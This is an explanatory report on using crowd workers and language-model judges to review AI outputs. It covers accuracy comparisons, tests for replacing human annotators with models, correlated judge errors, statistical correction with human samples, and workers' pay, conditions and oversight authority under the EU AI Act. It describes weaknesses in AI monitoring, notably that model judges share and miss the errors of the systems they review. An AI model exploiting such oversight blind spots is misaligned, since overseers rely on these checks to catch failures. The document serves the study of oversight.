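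Gold questions remain useful because they measure whether answers are right, whether a person or a chatbot produced them. But easy ones will not reveal a worker who relies on a chatbot, since the chatbot will get them right. The requester could instead build them from real errors that popular models miss but careful people can see. A worker who misses most of these errors is no use as a check on an AI system, and the requester does not need to prove why the worker missed them.

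Better survey answers on Prolific are a reason to expect better reviewing there, but none of these studies tested this by giving people on several platforms the same AI outputs with known errors. The researchers also collected their data before Mechanical Turk closed. Many of its workers had already moved to competitors, and the people who ran false accounts now have the same reason to move. New measurements are needed to find out whether the other platforms can keep them out.

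## Head-to-head tests of crowd workers and language models as reviewers

If workers may be passing questions to a chatbot anyway, a requester could ask the model directly and save most of the money. Researchers have compared crowd workers with language models since 2023. The results depend on the task, how the requester combines the crowd's answers, and who supplies the answers treated as correct.

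### Two comparisons on Mechanical Turk

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave 6,183 tweets and news articles to Mechanical Turk workers and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation, which of six topics it covered, and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. The workers and the model received the same instructions. The researchers admitted only workers in the United States who had Amazon's "Masters" status and an approval rate above 90%.

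An answer counted as correct if it matched a label that two trained political science students had agreed on. GPT-3.5 was more accurate than the workers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

The researchers left out texts on which the students disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Even so, the model was right only 59% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet from 2023 concerned content moderation. It gave the same label on 91–97% of repeated runs, while two workers agreed 56% of the time and two students 79%. But a model can make the same mistake on every run, so this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

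Gilardi and colleagues also judged workers one at a time, although requesters normally combine several answers and remove poor performers. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the crowd more fairly. In this study, 415 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. A biomedical expert who had helped to design these categories supplied the reference labels. All the papers were from 2022 or later, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training.

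The researchers collected 20 labels for each fragment through a basic interface and 20 more through an advanced one, which made workers wait before submitting. After each batch they checked the workers with the most suspicious answers and removed the bad ones. They then combined the labels in eight ways. These are results for the advanced interface, with two single annotators for comparison:

| Who labelled the fragments | Accuracy |
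|---|---|
| Majority vote of all workers | 44.2% |
| Best crowd method, without the removed workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% |
| A computer scientist who knew the categories well | 85.9% |
| Majority vote of all workers and GPT-4 | 51.7% |
| Best crowd method with GPT-4 added as one more worker | 87.5% |

The best crowd method was a simplified version of Dawid-Skene that estimates one accuracy figure for each worker. The choice of formula mattered more than removing bad workers. Discarding all labels from the removed workers raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 44.2% to 49.0%. Switching to the simplified Dawid-Skene then raised accuracy to 81.5%. The simplified Dawid-Skene reached only 51.7% with those labels left in, but MACE, a formula that estimates whether each worker is answering carelessly, reached 79.8% with every label included.

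Adding GPT-4 helped because it and the crowd were good at different categories. The best crowd method recognised 85% of the findings and GPT-4 recognised 78%, but GPT-4 was better at the other categories. Only two of the eight formulas for combining their answers beat GPT-4 alone, and in a plain majority vote the weak workers outvoted it. The researchers could pick the winning combination because they had an expert's answer for every fragment. A requester without those answers could easily have picked one that did worse than GPT-4 alone.

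Ten passes through the material with GPT-4 cost $122. The crowd cost $4,508, including $1,120 to recruit and test workers. Using one interface would have halved the labelling cost, but GPT-4 would still have been far cheaper. GPT-4 also took two days to set up, compared with several weeks for the crowd.

### Newer models

Later studies mostly find that language models apply written categories to text better than individual crowd workers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 Americans, recruited through CloudResearch Connect, each apply the coding instructions from a piece of published research to 20 texts. Half were texts on which language models agreed most, and half were texts on which they agreed least. The models agreed with the study's other human coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with those coders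 less often, on both easy and hard tasks.

Whether a model "outperforms humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowd workers from Prolific were right 69.0% of the time, and those who described themselves as experts in English did no better, at 68.5%. Local students with training in the subject scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language. A model that scored 75% would therefore outperform the crowd workers but not the students.

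Models can be unreliable too. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected judgments from crowd workers and six models about how long everyday events last. The researchers dropped two of the models, including GPT5-mini, because their answers agreed too little with the others'. They also repeatedly removed the least reliable worker in each batch until the remaining workers agreed well. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless workers, but it partly creates the high agreement and can exclude someone who is right when the rest are wrong.

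Most of these studies concern text that people wrote. They show how well a model can apply a set of categories, which is useful for review, but not whether it will catch another model's mistakes.

### A test for replacing people with a model

A requester rarely has an expert's answer for every item, so it can't simply measure accuracy as He and colleagues did. The alternative annotator test needs only a small sample that several people have labelled. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. For the online shop's photographs, it works like this:

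1. Set aside one worker, Ana, and keep the other workers' answers as the standard.
2. For each photograph, compare how many of the others the model agrees with and how many Ana agrees with. Record whether the model did better, Ana did better or they tied.
3. Work out how often the model did at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
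5. Use a statistical test to check that the model's figure is higher than Ana's reduced one by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat this for every worker, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

If the model and Ana tie on 80 of 100 photographs, and the model does better on 12 and Ana on 8, the model's figure is 0.92 and Ana's is 0.88. Subtracting the allowance lowers Ana's figure to 0.78, which puts the model clearly ahead. Without the allowance, the model leads by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for the price, even if it is no better than the workers.

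Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed the test with at least one version of the prompt. But they warn that a requester can make the test easier to pass by comparing the model with weak annotators, and advise always reporting how well the human annotators agreed with one another.

The basic test also has trouble with rare failures, which matter most in oversight. In one dataset, people rated how faithful machine-written summaries were to the original, and they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, passed the test for faithfulness, apparently because it gave the top score about as often as people did. Similarly, if nearly all the photographs in the shop were fine, a judge that approved every one might pass, because workers who raised a few false alarms would agree with one another less often than the judge agreed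 with them. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rare answers.

The original test is also hard to use with crowds because it needs each person to label enough items, and crowd workers often label a few and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave which answer. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human answers each, then replaces one answer per item with the model's. It measures agreement before and after the replacement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must not fall by 0.04 or more.

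They tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). The pass rate rose to 47.3% when a model could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The most successful model, Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of its 20 datasets.

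The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate speech dataset with the standard prompt. On a dataset called Loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but including the best model's answers lowered this to 0.61. The people evidently recognised something the models missed. A requester should therefore run the test on its own task instead of relying on a model's general reputation.

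A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for a particular group of people. Four models passed on a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed for every group. The other three failed for Latinx raters.

### Errors that judges and systems share

Both tests use human answers as the standard, so neither can detect an error that the model shares with the people. If most workers and the model mistake a statue for a nude person, the model's answer counts as correct.

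The problem is worse if some of the "human" answers came from a chatbot. Suppose a judge agrees with people's own answers 80% of the time and with answers pasted from a similar model 98% of the time. If a third of the workers paste, measured agreement rises to 86%, and the judge looks better because the check on it is weaker. Careless workers lower measured agreement. If a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, workers do so 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 70% of items. A requester can't interpret an agreement figure without knowing how good the human answers were.

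Some papers disclose that a model made some of their labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes testing a code-quality judge on 54 software projects. Experts had scored 15 of them, and a model adjusted to match the experts had scored the other 39. All the systems and judges came from one family of models, so the tests could not distinguish weaknesses of that family from weaknesses of model judges in general.

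There is strong evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so a better judge from another supplier may still share the errors of the model it reviews.

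Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. A judge tended to overrate models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. If a company uses an older model to review a newer one, the reported failures may therefore be the older model's mistakes.

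Using several judges helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Here that is 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to all fail on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

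These figures are limited evidence against model judges. Some wrong options in an exam are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too, so choosing at random is a low standard of comparison. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often two people would have made the same mistake. Also, on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so some model could have caught almost any given error, although it is difficult to know which model to believe.

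One solution is to let models settle the cases on which they agree and send the rest to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for historical documents that does this, using disagreement between models rather than one model's confidence score to decide when a person is needed. This approach saves human effort but misses errors that the models share. In the nine-judge experiment, all the judges were right on 290 items and all were wrong on 51. If they chose the same wrong label on each of those 51, about 15% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong, and nobody would review them. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the agreed cases as well.

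### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge that misses some failures can still help measure how often a system fails. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, combines a model's verdicts on many outputs with people's verdicts on a few. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) shows why both are useful with an example in which a system's true accuracy is 73.3%, but a model judge would estimate it at 70% on average. An estimate from 5,000 of the judge's verdicts is precise but about three points too low, while an estimate from 100 human verdicts is right on average but could be well off in any one sample.

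The correction subtracts the judge's average error in the human-checked sample:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

If a judge flags 5.8% of a random sample of outputs and people find failures in 8.0%, the judge's rate in the sample is 2.2 percentage points too low. If it flags 6.0% of all outputs, the corrected rate is 6.0 + 2.2 = 8.2%. This is slightly above the people's 8.0% because the judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of all outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer failures than usual.

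The correction moves the estimate by only 0.2 points, and its main benefit is precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty, which depends mostly on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose people check 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. The judge misses failures in 3.0% of the sample and raises false alarms in 0.8%, which explains why it finds a failure rate of 5.8% where people find 8.0%. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the human sample alone. Without the judge, people would have to check nearly 2,000 outputs to get the same precision.

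A poor judge can make the estimate worse. In this example, the basic method loses its advantage once the judge and the people disagree on more than about 7.4% of outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) summarises a later version, PPI++, which adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count, so a requester can rely less on a bad judge.

The outputs that people check must be a random sample of the ones the requester wants to know about. If people check only outputs that the judge flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the failures it missed, and the corrected rate will be too low. The standard calculation also assumes that earlier answers do not affect which outputs people check next, so a requester who uses those answers to choose new items needs one of the newer methods designed for that. Updating either the judge or the system requires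 a new sample.

The human labels have to be accurate, because the method estimates how the people would have labeled all the outputs, whether or not those labels are right. If they missed a quarter of the failures, they would find failures in 6.0% of the sample instead of 8.0%, and the corrected rate would be 6.2%. If they found every failure but also wrongly flagged 2% of the good outputs, the corrected rate would be about 10.0%. If they all copied the judge's verdicts, they would find failures in 5.8% of the sample, and the corrected rate would be the judge's original 6.0%. The errors would not be apparent from the calculation in any of these cases.

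*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested the method on three sets of exam questions, with correct answers available for 5% or 10% of the questions. With 5%, the estimated ranking of the models correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 on one set and 0.79 on another. These are good results for so few labels, but the labels were known to be correct, and a requester who pays crowd workers for labels can't assume that.

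Careful crowd labels may be more useful when a model does most of the reviewing, since each label affects the estimate for a hundred outputs instead of one. But the method corrects only the overall rate. The requester can learn that about 8,200 of the 100,000 outputs are bad without learning which bad ones the judge missed.

### Whether workers should be allowed to use AI

Prolific tells participants not to use AI tools in studies. *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that such bans will probably fail because detecting AI use is an "arms race". It also raises the concern that bans may be unfair, because workers on platforms that forbid AI may fall behind those who learn to use it. Another option it mentions is to let each requester choose a platform whose rules suit the job.

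The article favours openly permitting AI. It recommends that platforms build the tools into tasks, train workers and requesters to use them, recognise workers who become skilled at it, and make clear when someone has used AI. Workers have relied on scripts and other software for years, and the article treats language models as one more tool. It predicts that people will write fewer labels themselves and spend more time checking labels that models produce. It also warns that this checking may take longer than a simple yes-or-no question suggests, so platforms may have to change what they pay.

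The case against allowing AI assistance is strongest for this kind of checking. The article acknowledges that AI assistance can make labels less varied and that models trained on AI-made labels may get worse or repeat existing biases. In its examples, a model might summarise text alone and work with a person on common-sense questions, but people should validate AI-made labels. A requester could accept the article's general argument and still forbid AI for review tasks.

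Banning workers from using AI can still help. Asking them not to use it and making text harder to copy have both reduced its use in experiments, although Velutharambath and colleagues point out that such measures do not eliminate it. Even a partial reduction is valuable when the sample is meant to correct a model's errors.

If a requester openly permits AI, workers may defer to the suggestions they see. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a 2025 study in which showing people a model's labels made them more confident but no faster, and shifted their answers towards the model's. The requester could have workers record their own verdict before seeing the AI judge's, then use the first verdicts to measure the judge's errors and the revised ones to decide what to do with each output.

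## Surveys and interviews on pay, harm and authority

On a platform that pays by the task, workers earn less per hour if they take the time to record an independent verdict before seeing a model's answer. How well people review may depend on their pay, the content they have to look at, and what happens when they disagree with a requester. Researchers have measured pay fairly directly, but most of the evidence on the other two factors comes from interviews.

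### What the work paid

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, collected logs of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The logs came from a browser extension the workers had installed, which showed them what tasks paid per hour and recorded when they accepted each task and when they submitted it or gave up. Half of the workers earned less than about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

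These figures are low partly because they include unpaid time. A worker's hourly pay is

approved rewards ÷ (time on submitted tasks + time on abandoned tasks + time between tasks)

Suppose a worker completes $8 worth of tasks in an hour. If they also spend 20 minutes on tasks they abandon and 10 minutes looking for new ones, they earn $5.33 an hour. If requesters reject 5% of the work, their hourly pay falls to $5.07.

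Abandoned tasks took up 45,778 hours in the logs, nearly a third of all recorded task time. Hara and colleagues could not tell why workers gave up, but suggest unclear instructions and broken pages as possible reasons. The total probably overstates the wasted effort. Half of the abandoned tasks lasted less than 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones account for most of the hours. Some workers may have left a task open. Many also accepted several tasks at once, and the simplest calculation included the time each task spent in the queue. When the researchers counted overlapping time only once, their estimate of median pay rose from $1.77 to $2.11 an hour.

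Counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work time lowered the median again, to $1.99. This figure leaves out longer searches for work, so it probably understates how much searching lowers pay. Rejection cost workers little money directly. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the extension recorded, though it recorded outcomes for fewer than a third of tasks.

The $2 figure is for the typical worker in the logs, who was not necessarily experienced. Half of the workers earned less than $12 in total while using the extension. The researchers also did not know who the workers were, and some may have lived in countries where the US minimum wage is a poor comparison.

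Pay varied widely between requesters. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed work, but some of those who paid least posted enormous numbers of tasks. It also varied by type of work, which matters here because some types resemble the review of AI outputs:

| Type of task | Median pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Rating, categorising or reviewing images, articles, products and videos | $8.94 |
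| Surveys | $4.88 |
| Finding information, such as a company's phone number | $3.78 |
| Verifying images, detecting spam, checking audio and testing websites | $3.60 |
| Creating content, mostly transcription | $1.26 |

A worker who rated videos all day could therefore have earned several times as much as one who transcribed receipts. The researchers used software to sort tasks by their titles and descriptions, so the categories are rough.

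In February 2016, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,370 workers by posting a task on Mechanical Turk. Its report, *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, reports that 52% of those asked about pay said they typically earned less than $5 an hour, and 8% said they earned $8 or more. Workers estimated their own pay because Amazon did not show them how long they had spent on the site. People who chose to take a survey may also have differed from those who spent their time transcribing. Even so, both the survey and the logs indicate that few workers earned the minimum wage.

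Conditions on the platform looked better in two surveys of 4,094 workers, designed to represent Mechanical Turk's US workforce. The workers' finances were similar to the general population's, and most did not find the work stressful or the requesters abusive. Workers said it was possible to earn more than $10 an hour, which is consistent with the logs if experienced workers knew which tasks to choose.

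There is less evidence about the platforms that are still open. Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour applies to the median completion time, so slower participants can earn less. If a study pays 80 cents for a median of six minutes, someone who takes nine minutes earns $5.33 an hour. Time spent waiting for a study lowers this further. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), one worker said that work involving disturbing content paid $12.50 an hour. That is well above the federal minimum wage, but it is one person's report, and others in the study thought $30 to $50 an hour would be fair.

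### How requesters set pay and judge work

Requesters often set pay without knowing how long the work takes. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people in the United States who had posted AI-related tasks, 46 of them on Mechanical Turk. Eleven set pay by multiplying their local minimum wage by the time they expected a task to take. Another 11 picked an amount that felt right, such as 50 cents. Of those who explained how they estimated the time, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked colleagues to try the task and only three tested it on workers.

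Most requesters also had little idea who the workers were. One called them "strangers on the platform", and many assumed that the workers represented the general public, although requesters set filters that made this less likely. Some required an approval rating of 95% and others 99%, and the minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Requesters did not wonder who had given the answers unless they looked bad, in which case they blamed "bad actors".

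The interviewers were mostly students who found requesters partly through their own contacts, so the counts do not show how common each practice is. Of the 52 requesters, 19 had asked workers for feedback on a tool or system, such as how accurate an image classifier was or how natural a chatbot sounded. So some of these practices probably affect people who check AI outputs.

### Speed, dissent and missing context

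Paying by the task rewards speed. If the online shop pays ten cents a photograph, a worker who spends 20 seconds on each earns $18 an hour, and one who spends 40 seconds earns $9. It is less certain that this makes people miss more errors, since experiments that changed crowd workers' rewards reached different conclusions. Speed can also be a sign of skill. One requester rejected work that took far less time than the team's own trials, but Rothschild and colleagues point out that someone who draws boxes around objects all day will be much quicker than a requester who has drawn a few.

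Rejection may discourage workers from disagreeing. Some requesters treated the most common answer as correct and rejected any different answers. Suppose the shop did this with five workers on each photograph, and each of the others has a 70% chance of mistaking the statue for a nude person. A worker who correctly answers "statue" will be in the minority and lose the payment 65% of the time, compared with 8% for a worker who answers "nude". Anyone who recognises that the photograph is likely to mislead others therefore has a financial reason to give the wrong answer.

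Rejections can harm workers far more by lowering their approval ratings than by denying them payment. If one requester rejects 50 tasks from a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections, the worker's approval rating drops to 95.2%. The worker then needs another 3,950 approvals without a rejection to get back to 99%, and until then cannot take tasks that require that rating. Turkopticon, the workers' advocacy group, campaigned against such mass rejections, which let a requester keep the work without paying for it and could force people into the worst-paid tasks while they rebuilt their ratings. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* mentions emails in which workers told researchers how much pressure they felt to get their work approved.

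The low rejection rate in the logs may partly reflect this pressure. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on tasks they feared a requester would reject. Reviewers might similarly avoid difficult photographs or give the answer they expect others to give. The interviews show that requesters punish disagreement, but not how often workers change their answers as a result. Measuring that would require an experiment in which two groups review the same misleading items and only one group has its minority answers rejected.

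Anonymity deprives both requesters and workers of context. A requester who doesn't know who answered cannot tell whether the crowd left out people who would have noticed a problem. Experiments support this concern, since people of different ages ranked chatbots differently. Workers often don't know who will use their answers or what effects a mistake would have. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, writes for the magazine In These Times, in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, that she inferred who one requester was after saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. Reviewers would probably do better if they knew the purpose of the work, but the interview studies did not test this.

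### Warnings about harmful content

Pawloski recalls moderation jobs that showed workers hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, to train software for YouTube. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could limit such work to people who had agreed to see adult content. In Hara and colleagues' logs, tasks with this restriction paid a median of $4.25 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks with no entry requirements. But tasks that required a certain number of past approvals paid $4.14, so the higher pay may have had little to do with the content.

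The people who design such tasks disagree about what counts as a warning. *Locating Risk* is based on interviews with 23 of them, mostly in industry. One thought it was enough to describe the task honestly, and another added keywords such as "toxicity". A third warned workers that they might feel fear and depression. The designers mostly guessed at what workers could tolerate. One assumed that crowd workers had already seen the worst of the internet, while another went through the material with colleagues to decide how much was acceptable.

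Many worried that warnings would deter people or influence their answers. A person told to expect racist chatbot replies may look harder for racism than an ordinary user would. Others thought warnings improved the work, and one designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Neither side had tested its view by giving the same task with and without a warning, which would be fairly easy to do.

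Designers also had few ways to find out that they had caused harm. One found out when a worker wrote to say that a task had given him post-traumatic stress. Another had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so it missed people who had quit because they were upset. One designer worked around a similar problem by making a form appear when somebody tried to leave.

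Qian and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, interviewed 15 task designers, 11 workers and three people from two platforms about possible solutions. Workers wanted specific warnings and the freedom to stop. One said they found part of a task very stressful but felt there was "no option than to complete it". Several wanted to be paid for the part they had finished if they stopped. In the earlier interviews, a designer had told workers they could leave at any time without harm to their standing, but they would lose their pay. *Are all "research fields" equal?* (2016) argues that the unequal power between researchers and workers makes it hard to withdraw from a study without a penalty.

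Each proposed solution had a drawback. Filters would let workers hide certain kinds of task, but designers feared losing participants, and some workers feared losing income. Some workers also found out what they could not bear only after seeing it. Higher pay would recognise the burden, but it might tempt people into work that would hurt them. One platform representative suggested telling workers the odds of seeing something harmful, such as 1 in 100. Another option was to let them do five extra harmless items in place of one harmful item, for the same pay.

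Designers also defined "sensitive" content differently. One took it to mean private information about workers, and another took it to mean anything that might upset someone who had experienced it. A platform's yes-or-no setting for sensitive content cannot work well when people disagree about what the word means. One platform representative acknowledged that such a setting also gives the company "some cover".

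These interviews are good evidence of disagreement and missing safeguards, but they do not show how many crowd workers suffer lasting harm. Research on employed content moderators has found serious psychological distress, but moderators may see such material all day for months, while a crowd worker may see it for an hour. Crowd workers usually have no counsellor to turn to, though. Qian and colleagues say they gave priority to workers' descriptions of harm when accounts conflicted.

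### Gaps in ethics review

A university ethics board might catch some of these problems before a study starts. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, checked how often papers that used crowd workers mentioned such a review, what they paid, and whether workers had consented. NeurIPS and ICLR are leading AI conferences, and CHI is a conference on how people use computers.

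| Where the papers appeared | Papers | Mentioned ethics review | Mentioned pay | Mentioned consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer's AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer's psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The gap is partly because psychologists usually study the workers themselves, while about 70% of the papers at the two AI conferences asked workers to evaluate something, such as a model's outputs. But even among NeurIPS papers that studied people's behaviour, only 45% mentioned ethics review, compared with 73% in psychology. Some authors may also have obtained approval without mentioning it, so the table may understate how much review took place.

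Asking authors directly about pay seems to make them more likely to report it. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference began asking authors to report hourly pay and any ethics approval. The share of papers mentioning pay rose from 12% to 54%, but the share mentioning ethics review barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

One reason may be that researchers don't know whether the rules apply. The main US regulations, called the Common Rule, define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. A worker who labels the garden statue provides information about a photograph, but the same answer becomes information about the worker if the researcher uses it to study how often different workers make mistakes. Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that people who only label data are best understood as extra members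 of the research team, because the researchers could have done the labelling themselves. Some universities' boards take a similar view, while others count almost any interaction as human-subjects research if its results will be published.

This leaves a loophole. If one team collects workers' answers and publishes them with anonymous IDs, and a second team uses them to study the workers, neither may need a review, although a single team that did both would. Whether workers count as human subjects also has little to do with how unpleasant the work is. Kaushik and colleagues cite a study in which workers had to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. By the paper's reasoning, these workers might not be human subjects.

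Even when ethics review happens, it does not guarantee good conditions for workers. In Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, a former Harvard graduate student describes paying hundreds of Americans living in poverty about $2 an hour with her ethics board's approval. All the academics interviewed for *Locating Risk* said their boards had exempted their studies from the stricter rules. The Common Rule covers only institutions that take federal money or agree to follow the rule, so a company that pays crowdworkers to check its own product may face no outside review. Some companies had internal guidelines, but one designer said there would be no consequences for ignoring them.

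### The closure and the value of flexible work

Workers had no say in Mechanical Turk's closure and had about a month to prepare for it. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that only some users saw the banner announcing it, and most workers she encountered learned the news from one another. Amazon's email followed two days after the first reports. Kauffman started on the platform in 2015, when illness required her to work from home, and it became her full-time job. She rejects the argument that people like her chose low pay, saying she had "no meaningful choice".

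Kauffman and Pawloski have both been organisers with Turkopticon, so they heard from many workers who had run into trouble. They describe account suspensions without explanation, requesters who refused to pay, and security rules that could ban relatives for sharing an internet connection. Pawloski says the group helped more than 1,000 people overturn mistaken suspensions. Their testimony is first-hand evidence that these things happened, but people who seek help from an advocacy group are not a random sample of workers.

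Many workers valued the platform. In Pew Research Center's survey, 53% said it provided very little of their income, and more than half said their hours varied considerably from week to week. In the two surveys that found better conditions, people said they would not give up the flexibility for less than $25 an hour. The offer was hypothetical, but their answers suggest that much of what they got from the work was not hourly pay.

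These findings are compatible with Kauffman's account, since flexible work can be a useful extra for most people and a precarious living for the rest. A quarter of the workers in Pew's survey got most or all of their income from the platform, and 61% of this group lived in households earning less than $40,000 a year. They had the most to lose from a closure at short notice, although nobody knows how many such workers were left by 2026.

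### Providing evidence and being the overseer

Workers who can lose a payment for disagreeing, and can lose access to work without explanation, are in a weak position to challenge a company's system. The European Union's AI Act sets a higher standard for the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The online shop's nudity filter would not normally count as high-risk.

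Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

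Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

A requester can find competent crowd workers and train them by testing them on realistic errors and teaching them the policy, as Twitter did with its hand-picked judges. Giving them authority is harder. A typical crowd worker sees one output at a time, does not know how often the system fails, and casts one of several votes. The worker can mark an output as wrong but cannot stop the system or insist that somebody investigate.

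Suppose a company uses software to reject job applicants and pays five people to judge each of a sample of rejections, with personal details removed. If four of the five think a rejection was unreasonable, their votes are evidence against it. The overseer is the recruiter who reads that evidence, understands the software's weaknesses and can reinstate the applicant. If nobody with that power reads the votes, the company does not have human oversight in the Act's sense, even though it paid for human review.

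Neither article requires an overseer to be an employee. A company could train a small group of platform workers, show them the system's overall record, pay them for their time regardless of what they conclude, and let them suspend the system. They might then meet the requirements, but their work would be very different from a ten-cent task. With some exceptions, the Act also prohibits anyone from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Two anonymous workers who agree about a pair of photographs may not have that competence, training or authority.
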